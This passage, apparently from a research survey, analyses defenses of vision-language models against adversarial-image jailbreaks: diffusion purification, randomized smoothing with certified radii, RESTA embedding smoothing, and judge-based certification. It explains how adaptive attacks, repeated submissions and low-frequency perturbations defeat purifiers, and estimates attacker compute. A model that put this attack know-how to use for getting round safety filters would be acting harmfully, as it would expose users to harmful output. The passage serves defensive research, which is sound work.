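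Lee and Kim proposed an improved purifier that repeats purification with gradually increasing noise. It scored 55.8%, nine points higher than DiffPure with the same classifier, but the best adversarially trained classifier of that size scored 66.0%. Their purifier scored 88.4% when tested with BPDA, which shows how misleading that test can be.

### How far DiffPure has fallen

Later re-evaluations also showed that the original figures were much too high. Kang and colleagues reported robust accuracy more than 20% lower on CIFAR-10 than under earlier attacks, and more than 10% lower on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, at 4/255. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) computed gradients through the complete purification process and measured 45.8% for DiffPure. The closest comparison in Lee and Kim's results is 51.1%, for DiffPure with a larger classifier than the one in the table.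 Doubling the number of attack steps, or the number of runs averaged at each step, changed the result by less than half a percentage point.

Under a strict budget of 8/255, DiffPure still protects close to half of the images, though this is far below the original claim.

Some purifiers fail once the attacker can exceed that budget. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that attacks on a purified classifier mostly work by misleading the diffusion model, so that the purifier produces an adversarial image. They also designed a low-frequency attack, which changes broad areas of a picture smoothly. It limits how different the result looks instead of applying the standard cap to each pixel. A denoiser has trouble removing such changes because they resemble the normal content of photographs. In a test with this attack, *TARO* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 0.0% on CIFAR-10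 for both a recent version of DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in a single step. The test used only 64 images, each over three trials, but the result is clear. Two newer defenses, including the purifier that *TARO* introduces, did substantially better.

A zero under that attack does not contradict the 45.8%, because the attacks have different constraints. The looser constraints are more realistic for jailbreaks, since the attacker doesn't need to hide the change.

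Most tests also give the attacker a single try. Because the purifier is random, an image that fails once may succeed when the attacker submits it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An image that gets through 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, warn that tests with one attempt underestimate this risk. They also found a flaw in averaging gradients over random runs. The gradients from different runs can point in different directions, and their average may then be a poor guide to any of them. Their attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to exploit. So although more averaging did not strengthen the attack that plateaued near 46%, a different attack might do better. *DiffBreak*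 goes further and describes diffusion purification as collapsing once a test accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

### What researchers have tested on VLMs

There is much less evidence for chat models, but Fu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on DiffCAP, the purifier that sets the amount of noise for each image. They attacked LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another small open model, at a budget of 8/255, using 100 images from each of four datasets. The COCO and Flickr30k rows give CIDEr scores for captions, and the TextVQA and VQAv2 rows give the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last two columns show results after DiffCAP processed the attacked images.

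| Model and dataset | Clean, no purifier | Clean, with DiffCAP | BPDA attack | BPDA attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 90.1 | 92.4 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 63.9 | 62.7 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 23.1 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 46.2 | 47.1 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA, COCO | 125.9 | 122.2 | 115.9 | 114.9 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 81.7 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
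| LLaVA, TextVQA | 36.9 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 65.4 | 66.9 |

Compared with clean images and no purifier, the losses range from 1.7 to 15.2 points. Most of the largest loss comes from DiffCAP itself, which lowered LLaVA's TextVQA score from 36.9% to 25.1% on clean images. The attack lowered it by only another 3.4 points. DiffCAP clearly gives some protection, since an ordinary attack at the same budget reduced LLaVA's COCO score to 11.3 without a purifier.

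Fu and colleagues conclude that DiffCAP resists adaptive attacks because the amount of purification varies from image to image, which defeats simple approximations of the gradient. That may be true, but we would expect the same result if DiffCAP were merely hard to differentiate. Their attack computed gradients as if DiffCAP left the image unchanged. This is the simplest form of BPDA, and Kang and colleagues note that earlier work had already shown it to be ineffective against diffusion purifiers. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored about 81% under BPDA and about 46% under full gradients.

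Averaging over several runs should normally help an attacker against a randomized defense, but in four of the table's eight rows it made the attack weaker, which is a further hint that the gradients were poor. With only 100 images per dataset, some of that could be chance. But Fu and colleagues averaged over just three runs and took 50 attack steps, while the stronger tests on CIFAR-10 used 20 runs and 200 steps, so the attack could probably have been improved.

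The experiment also reveals little about whether an attacker could make DiffCAP stop too early. The tester ran the real stopping rule on every image, but the approximated gradient carried no information about it. This matters because DiffCAP saves time by adding less noise than DiffPure, and less noise may mean less protection. In Lee and Kim's tests with direct gradients, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the amount of noise up to about a fifth of the full diffusion process, well beyond the level at which DiffCAP usually stops.

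Fu and colleagues also used BPDA to compare DiffCAP with DiffPure on LLaVA's captions at 8/255, and DiffCAP scored 11.7 CIDEr points higher. This ranking should be treated as provisional because, in the case of GDMP, BPDA could not distinguish a purifier that held up moderately well from one that nearly failed.

All of these adaptive tests involve captioning images or answering questions about them. DiffCAP's small jailbreak test used the 2023 attack without adapting it to the purifier.

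DiffPure-VLM's results have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues' formula for the attacker's goal includes the VLM and the harmful target text but no purifier, and for MiniGPT-4 they reused images from Qi and colleagues' experiments. It is unknown how much of the improvement would remain against an attacker who adapts to the purifier. DiffPure-VLM also pairs a purifier with a specially trained model. This resembles a combination that seemed to help classifiers until Lee and Kim tested it properly, although those classifiers were trained on adversarial examples rather than random noise.

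In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) surveyed fifty papers on diffusion models in attacks and defenses. They report that no one had yet tested CoDefend with an attack that differentiates through its purifier, and they recommend doing so. Their survey leaves DiffCAP out of its main catalog, so this finding should not be generalized to every purifier for VLMs.

CoDefend trains its purifier on attacked images. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on classifiers by training a diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones. Under their strong full-gradient attack on CIFAR-10, this model was on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure. If CoDefend's training brings a gain of that size, it would help but would not change the overall conclusion about purification.

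Malik and colleagues' test of random noise as a defense, against an attacker who expected it, comes closest to a favorable adaptive result for VLMs. The defense has no denoising chain, so its gradients are much easier to compute and the test is easier to trust. But this test, too, measured only the model's descriptions and answers.

### Do the classifier results carry over?

There are good reasons to expect purified VLMs to lose much of their apparent robustness under a better attack. The purifier made earlier tests on image classifiers unreliable, and VLM defenses use largely the same kind of purifier. Wang, Fu and their colleagues all used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and Lee and Kim attacked a version of DiffPure that used a model from the same family. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, its classification accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.5% to 38.7%. The VLM after the purifier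 adds no comparable obstacle, because attackers have been computing gradients through open VLMs since 2023.

The perturbation budgets also favor the attacker. The jailbreaks in the 2023 experiments used budgets of 16/255 to 64/255, two to eight times the budget in the CIFAR-10 tests. The attacker could also alter 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image has.

A jailbreak is a harder goal than a wrong label, however. An attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier succeeds if the model picks any of nine wrong categories, while a jailbreak has to make the model comply instead of refusing and keep it complying for a whole answer. The perturbation must also survive many different random purifications, and optimized images seem to be fragile, since Cui and colleagues found that images made for one VLM often fail on others. A purified VLM may well resist jailbreaks better than a purified classifier resists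 mislabeling, but nobody can tell from the current experiments. Defenses for text-only language models give little reason for optimism, since researchers in 2025 broke most of the published defenses they examined once they tailored their attacks to each one.

Defenders can point out that a proper adaptive attack takes a lot of computation, and Li and colleagues agree. That may put off casual users, but it won't stop a determined attacker. An attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per step needs 4,000 purifications. Fu and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds for one run of DiffPure, so the purifications alone would take roughly two and a half hours on a single processor. Computing gradients takes longer, and a jailbreak may need many more steps than an attack that only causes a wrong label. But even ten times as long would be about a day. Attackers can also reuse the result, because a single image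 can work for many harmful requests.

Randomness protects a chat service less than it protects a classifier, because the attacker can read the model's answer, see immediately whether the image worked, and upload it again if it didn't. An operator could reuse the same noise whenever someone uploads the same image, but the attacker could get new noise by changing one pixel. Limiting or detecting repeated requests would probably help more.

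The most persuasive argument for purification is that many attackers cannot obtain the model's weights, so they cannot compute gradients through the defense. When Lee and Kim attacked their improved purifier using only queries, robust accuracy was 89.4%, slightly below the 90.2% on clean images. Purification might therefore work well for a commercial model with secret weights, but optimized perturbations are a minor threat to such models even without it.

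The threat is greater for a public service built on an open VLM, because the attacker can download the VLM and, if the operator uses a standard purifier, the diffusion model too. (People who run the open model on their own computers need no adaptive attack, since they can leave the purifier out.) The operator could keep the purifier's settings secret, but this may not help much. Lee and Kim tested attackers who had the right diffusion model but assumed a different denoising method than the defender used. This wrong assumption raised robust accuracy by only about two or three points. A privately trained diffusion model would be harder to imitate, but its protection would then depend partly on keeping it private.

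## Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

Randomized smoothing's guarantee comes from a theorem about random noise, so the method doesn't have to be tested against every new attack, as a purifier does. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the version of the theorem that later work builds on. Others had already proved weaker guarantees for the same procedure.

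### Voting over noisy copies

The method starts from any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of an image $x$, runs $f$ on the noisy copy and records the decision. After many repetitions it returns the most common decision. This vote defines a new classifier $g$, the smoothed classifier:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

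Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so a $\sigma$ of 0.5 is about 128 of the 255 brightness steps.

An attacker can often change $f$'s decision on a single image with a tiny perturbation. Changing the vote is harder because the perturbation has to change $f$'s decision on a large share of the noisy copies, where much stronger random noise mostly masks its effect.

The theorem makes this precise. Suppose there are two possible decisions, and let $p$ be the probability that $f$ returns the more common one on a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, then $g$ makes the same decision for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

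$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$R$ is the certified radius. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back to the matching $z$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a bare majority gives a radius of almost 0, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$. A majority of 84% gives a radius of about 0.5, and one of 99% gives about 1.16.

With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the probability $p_B$ of the runner-up:

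$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to the runner-up. Then $p_B = 1 - p$, and the formula reduces to the one for two classes.

A perturbation with an l2 norm of 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The 2023 jailbreak images were allowed to change far more than this.

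### Why a small change cannot flip the vote

The noisy copies of $x$ form a round cloud centered on $x$. The noisy copies of $x + \delta$ form the same cloud shifted by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the two clouds overlap heavily, so a set of images that contains 99% of the first must also contain much of the second.

To find out how much, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier. Among all classifiers that return the majority decision with probability $p$ around $x$, they want the one that returns it least often around $x+\delta$. The answer comes from an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. The worst classifier gives the majority decision to exactly those images that are most typical of the old cloud relative to the new one. At an image $z$, the density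 of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.

This reduces a problem with 150,528 dimensions to one with a single dimension, a bell curve and a cutoff. The cutoff lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the old center. Moving the center toward it by $\|\delta\|_2$ leaves the majority decision with a probability of at least

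$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The majority's share of the vote stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the certified radius. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.99, a perturbation of size 0.5 can lower the majority to 91% at worst, and one of size 1 can lower it to 63%. The vote could be tied only if the perturbation reached a size of about 1.16.

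The proof uses no information about $f$ except $p$, so the base classifier can be a very large network or several models in a row, and it can even be randomized. Most other certification methods have to track how a change to the input spreads through every layer, and in 2019 none of them worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that $R$ is the largest radius anyone can certify from $p$ alone. For any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same $p$ would change its vote. A real network may be less fragile than this worst case, so its vote may hold well beyond $R$.

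### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it from a sample:

1. Run $f$ on a small number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the most common decision as the candidate.
2. Run $f$ on $n$ new noisy copies (they used 100,000) and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on $p$, chosen so that it exceeds the true $p$ with a probability of at most $\alpha$.
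4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because a decision that won the first vote partly by luck would look more popular than it is.

A smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because an unlucky draw of noise can produce a radius that is too large. The failure probability $\alpha$ is usually 0.001, so an operator who certified a million images could end up with as many as 1,000 wrong certificates.

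The confidence bound shortens the radius. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 990 of 1,000 votes agree. The observed share of 99% would give a radius of 1.16, but the lower bound is about 97.6%, which gives a radius of about 0.99. If only 60 of 100 votes agree, the bound falls below one half and the procedure abstains.

Even a unanimous vote certifies a limited radius. A classifier with majority probability $p$ produces $n$ matching votes with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives a lower bound on $p$ of $\alpha^{1/n}$ and a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. The table shows the result for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

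| Votes, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Each additional 0.3 to 0.5 of certified radius requires ten times as much computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single GPU to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies, with a classifier far smaller than a VLM.

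Computing the decision without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, though the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%.

An attacker can also cause abstentions with a perturbation inside the certified radius that leaves the majority too close to one half for a small sample to confirm. This matters less for jailbreaks than for classifiers in general, because if a chat service refuses whenever the vote is unclear, attackers who force an abstention only get their own request refused.

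### How much noise to add

For a given $p$, doubling $\sigma$ doubles the radius. But more noise also hides more of the picture, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and $p$ falls. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues labeled 67% of unattacked images correctly with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% with $\sigma = 1$.

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least a given certified radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3, using the best of the three noise levels for each radius.

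Large images can tolerate more noise than small ones. An object in a 224-by-224 picture covers many more pixels than the same object in a 56-by-56 picture, and its outline stays visible under noise that would make the smaller version unrecognizable.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues found that adding noise to an image makes MiniGPT-4 produce toxic answers more often, even when nobody has attacked the image. Heavy noise could therefore shift a chat model's majority vote toward harmful answers.

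### Denoised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because networks trained only on clean images do badly under so much noise. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it is impossible for someone who can only access a model through a commercial service. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead passes each noisy copy through a denoiser and then an unchanged classifier, and the vote proceeds as before. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

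At a radius of 0.5, a standard ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% without a denoiser. A denoiser trained with access to the classifier raised this to 33%, and one trained without access raised it to 31%. Salman and colleagues also applied the method to the image recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without access to the underlying models.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. A diffusion model expects a picture that fades as noise grows, whereas smoothing adds noise without fading the picture. They therefore multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$ and choose the time $t$ at which

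$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)},$$

with $\sigma$ on the pixel scale that the diffusion model uses. Here $\alpha(t)$ is the noise schedule of the diffusion model, which has nothing to do with the failure probability $\alpha$.

DiffPure removes noise over many steps. Carlini and colleagues run the denoising network only once and use its estimate of the clean image. This estimate is blurry, but classifiers recognized it more easily than the sharper image from the usual multi-step process. That process adds some new noise at every step, which can introduce details that belong to a different object. A single pass also makes thousands of votes practical. A method that takes 18 steps without adding noise did better than the single pass in a test on CIFAR-10, but it needed 35 runs of the network per image.

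The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, from 10,000 votes per image.

| Certified radius | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 82.8 | 77.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.5 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 54.3 | 42.0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 38.1 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 13.1 |

The zeros appear because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. With 10,000 votes and $\alpha = 0.001$, that limit is about $3.2\sigma$, or 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the three noise levels. At radii below its limit, a weaker noise level always did better than a stronger one. An operator who wants a radius of 2 has to use the strongest noise, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images by almost 23 points compared with the weakest.

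At a radius of 0.5, the 71.1% is far above the 49% of Cohen and colleagues, although some of the gain comes from a larger classifier trained on more data. At a radius of 3, the advantage is only about one point. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is very heavy.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the problem to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. If $\varepsilon$ is the true noise before scaling by $\sigma$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the estimate, the denoised image is

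$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma(\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon),$$

so stronger noise magnifies any error. They fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images made from the noise most likely to mislead it. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54% to 64% at a radius of 1 and from 13% to 29% at a radius of 3. About half of that gain also came from fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images. They certified only 100 images, so these figures are rough.

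Denoised smoothing and DiffPure both add noise to the input, denoise it with a diffusion model, and pass the result to the protected model. DiffPure does this once and relies on the diffusion model to remove the attack. Denoised smoothing repeats the process thousands of times, takes a vote over the outputs, and computes a certified radius from the vote. Its denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. The certificate is still valid if part of the attack survives denoising, because the vote is taken over the outputs of the whole process.

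Attacks with better gradients lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy, but they cannot reduce a certified radius. However, the radius covers much smaller input changes than tests of DiffPure allow.

### Smoothing without a certificate

Many defenses, such as JailGuard, average or vote over noisy copies without proving a robustness guarantee. RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation) is closer to randomized smoothing and easier to confuse with a certified defense. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) designed it for text models in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. It adds noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's words. The model then predicts the next token for each of ten noisy copies, and the most common prediction is added to the answer. RESTA stops voting after 20 tokens to save computation, since a reply that begins with a refusal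 usually continues as one.

Hase and colleagues tried several kinds of noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise pushes an embedding in every direction, which may damage its meaning. Directional noise only lengthens or shortens the embedding:

$$e \;\mapsto\; e + z\,\frac{e}{\|e\|_2}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

In *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino extended RESTA to VLMs by adding noise to the combined sequence of image and text embeddings. They tested it on two small open models with JailBreakV-28K, a varied collection of multimodal jailbreaks, and measured usefulness with the ScienceQA question set. The table shows their results with directional noise, in percent.

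| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, RESTA | ScienceQA accuracy, no defense | ScienceQA accuracy, RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 50.1 | 25.9 | 64.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 56.3 | 28.5 | 71.4 | 69.3 |

RESTA halved the attack success rate and lowered accuracy by less than three points. Ordinary Gaussian noise gave a worse trade-off. The absolute rates are less certain than the improvement because the judge model was Llama Guard 3. When Hase and colleagues checked that model against the records of an earlier benchmark, it flagged 36 of 54 failed attacks as successful jailbreaks.

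These results carry no guarantee, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues cannot provide one for directional noise. Their proof requires the noisy copies of the original input to overlap with those of the altered input. Directional noise spreads an embedding along a single line through the origin. If an attacker rotates the embedding even slightly, its noisy copies lie on a different line, and the two sets barely overlap.

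Ten votes would also be far too few. Even if all ten agreed, the lower bound on $p$ would be 50.1% at $\alpha = 0.001$, so the radius would be practically zero.

RESTA's protection therefore has to be tested with attacks, like a purifier's. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino leave adaptive attacks to future work. Even against attacks prepared without RESTA in mind, the text version's protection was uneven. On the open model Vicuna, it lowered the success rate of an attack that appends computed nonsense to the prompt from 94% to 2%. At the same noise level, the success rate of an attack that uses a second language model to write persuasive prompts fell from 84% to 30%.

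### First steps toward vision-language models

The first certificates for models that combine images and text were for CLIP, which can work as a classifier as well as a vision encoder. To classify a picture, CLIP computes one embedding for the picture and one for each of several descriptions, such as "a picture of a ship", and picks the description whose embedding matches best. Users can write their own descriptions, but every new wording creates a new classifier that needs its own certificate. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 votes takes about 67 seconds.

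Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, reuse earlier certificates to save time. Suppose that an old wording has a majority probability of at least $p$, and that the old and new wordings lead to different decisions on at most a share $\zeta$ of the noisy copies. The new majority probability is then at least $p - \zeta$, which gives

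$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p = 0.99$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, the radius shrinks from 0.58 to 0.51. Estimating a small $\zeta$ takes only 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000. But only about 30% of pictures had a similar enough old wording at this noise level, so the average speedup was only 1.2 to 2.4 times, depending on the model and dataset.

Storing the image embeddings helped much more. The embeddings of the noisy pictures don't depend on the descriptions, so CLIP has to compute them only once. Certifying a new wording then took 1.44 seconds and gave exactly the same radius as the full procedure. The stored embeddings take up hundreds of megabytes per picture.

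Nirala and colleagues also tried replacing the stored embeddings with random draws from a bell curve fitted to them. This was about three times faster again, but the fit is only approximate, and some radii were larger than the certified ones. Lowering the estimate of $p$ by 1% prevented this in almost all their tests, but without a proof, the fastest version is a heuristic.

None of this makes CLIP itself more robust. It was trained on clean images, and its certified accuracy dropped considerably as the noise grew. Nirala and colleagues measured their radii after CLIP's standard rescaling of pixel values and report that CLIP's robustness in terms of the original pixels is quite limited.

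Stored embeddings would save a chat model much less time, because a new prompt would not require rerunning the vision encoder but the language model would still have to write a new reply for every noisy copy. Jain and colleagues note that certification works best for single components such as encoders and remains difficult for the whole process through to the written reply. The theorem also requires a vote among classes, so free-text replies must first be sorted into them. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a judge model to classify replies as harmful or harmless.

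## Certifying that a generated answer is harmless

Randomized smoothing relies on a majority vote, so it needs few enough classes for many of the votes to agree. Chat models write free text, and as Seferis and colleagues point out, if every distinct text is its own class, a model with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and replies of up to $L$ tokens has about $T^L$ classes. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and replies of 100 tokens, that is more than $10^{450}$.

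If a VLM refuses a harmful request on all 1,000 noisy copies of an image but words each refusal slightly differently, each text gets only one vote, so the procedure abstains even though every answer was harmless.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) faces the same obstacle in defending against attackers who tamper with a model's training data. Older certificates against tampering guarantee that the output stays identical. If the original reply starts with "You", any other first word counts as harmful, which makes no sense for ordinary language. Changing a single word also shifts the probabilities of all the words after it. The paper therefore certifies that the attacker cannot cause particular harmful outputs, which is a weaker but more useful guarantee.

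Some tasks avoid the problem because they have few possible answers. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a VLM that answers questions about medical images. It adds noise to the image and takes the most likely answer, so differences in the surrounding explanation don't count as different answers. A general chat assistant has no such short list, so whoever applies smoothing to it has to create one.

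### Voting on verdicts

Seferis and colleagues create the list with a judge model, which they call an oracle. Their procedure for harmful requests works as follows:

1. Keep the prompt fixed and make $n$ noisy copies of the image.
2. Let the VLM answer the prompt once for each copy.
3. Let the judge label each answer harmful or harmless.
4. Count the labels, compute a lower confidence bound on the majority's share, and convert it to a radius.

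The VLM and the judge together map an image to one of two labels, so they form a classifier, and the smoothing theorem applies to any classifier. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge labels the VLM's answer to a noisy copy of the image harmless. If $q$ is above one half, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ can change the majority verdict to harmful.

The certificate matters most when a harmful request arrives with an ordinary image and the model refuses it. It then guarantees that the majority verdict stays harmless however an attacker alters the image within the radius. Each certificate covers only one image and one prompt, so a reworded request needs a new one. Seferis and colleagues suggest that adding noise to the prompt's embeddings could extend the method to text, but they leave changes to characters and words for future work. The procedure also outputs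 a verdict instead of the original VLM's reply, so an operator still has to decide which text to send.

Seferis and colleagues use the same noisy copies to choose the leading class and to estimate its share, whereas Cohen and colleagues use separate ones. With two classes, this at most doubles the failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.002. An operator can avoid this increase by deciding in advance to test only whether "harmless" has a majority.

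### Robot commands and equivalent answers

The same idea works for other short lists. Seferis and colleagues describe a service robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a command. The robot has a fixed set of commands, such as moving its base forward, opening its gripper or raising its arm, and each command is a class. The judge only has to correct typing errors in the model's output, which is much easier than recognizing harm.

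Their most general version has no fixed list. The judge compares each new answer with the answers collected so far. If one has the same meaning, that answer gets another vote; otherwise, the new answer starts its own group. The procedure returns the answer with the most votes.

Grouping should work for questions with short factual answers, such as what a road sign means. It will rarely produce a majority when a user asks for a poem or a travel plan, because two good replies can differ in substance.

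Grouping the answers also creates a statistical problem that the two-label version doesn't have. The smoothing theorem assumes that the classes exist before anyone draws the noise. Here the groups depend on which answers come first, and a judge may find that A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C. To fix this, the operator can use a first batch of noisy copies to pick a leading answer, then draw new copies and count how many of their answers match it. "Matches this answer" and "does not match it" are two classes fixed before the second draw, so the theorem applies.

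### Correcting for the judge's errors

An operator wants to know $p$, the probability that the answer to a noisy copy is in fact harmless. A judge model sometimes mislabels answers, so $q$ can differ from $p$.

Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge has a single error rate $e$, below one half, which is the same for harmful and harmless answers. A "harmless" label can then arise in two ways. Either the answer is harmless and the judge is right, or the answer is harmful and the judge is wrong:

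$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

If the judge labels 90% of answers harmless and errs 5% of the time, the real share of harmless answers is 0.85/0.90, or about 94.4%. The correction raises the estimate because most answers in this example are harmless, so the judge has more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake than to miss a harmful one.

The formula requires the exact error rate. If an operator knows only that the judge errs at most 5% of the time, inserting 5% can overstate the share of harmless answers, because the result grows with $e$. If the judge in the example made no errors, the real share would be 90%, which is lower than the formula's result. An error rate that is too high can even give an impossible result, such as a share of 104% with $q = 0.99$ and $e = 0.05$.

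Seferis and colleagues would use the uncorrected radius when $e$ is unknown. If $q$ is above one half, the corrected value rises with $e$, so it is smallest at $e = 0$, where it equals $q$. They conclude that $q$ is a safe lower bound on $p$ as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

### Errors that go one way

The conclusion follows from the assumption, but real judges have no reason to make both kinds of error equally often. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, allows the two rates to differ. Let $e_{\text{miss}}$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmless, and $e_{\text{alarm}}$ the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. Then

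$$q = p(1-e_{\text{alarm}}) + (1-p)\,e_{\text{miss}}, \qquad p = \frac{q-e_{\text{miss}}}{1-e_{\text{miss}}-e_{\text{alarm}}}.$$

If a judge misses 40% of harmful answers, never flags a harmless one, and labels 95% of answers harmless, the real share of harmless answers is 0.55/0.60, or about 91.7%. So $q$ is not a safe bound, even though both error rates are below one half. The table shows the real share for other judges that also label 95% of answers harmless. The last column gives the radius that the real share supports at $\sigma = 0.5$. An operator would calculate a radius of 0.82 from $q$.

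| Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Real share of harmless answers | Radius for real harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 0.82 |
| 3% | 3% | 97.9% | 1.01 |
| 40% | 4% | 98.2% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 0% | 91.7% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0% | 75.0% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0% | 50.0% | 0 |

In general, $q$ is a safe bound when the judge's misses do not outnumber its false alarms, which means

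$$(1-p)\,e_{\text{miss}} \le p\,e_{\text{alarm}}.$$

This condition is fairly mild if the VLM rarely gives harmful answers. For example, when 95% of answers are harmless, a judge that misses 40% of the harmful ones needs a false alarm rate of only about 2%.

The condition becomes much harder to meet as harmful answers become more common. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers to some prompt are harmful, and that the judge again misses 40% of them and raises no false alarms. Its overall error rate is only 24%, but it labels 64% of the answers harmless. With enough votes, the procedure would certify a harmless verdict within a radius of up to 0.18, even though most of the answers are harmful.

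Judges may flag harmless answers or miss harmful ones, depending on the judge and the kind of answer. False alarms, like those of Llama Guard 3 in Hase and colleagues' check, only make a certificate too cautious. But toxicity scorers can miss calmly worded instructions for a crime. A judge with a low average error rate on a benchmark may also miss most of the harmful answers to one particular prompt. Each certificate concerns a single prompt, so the average error rate is not enough to support it.

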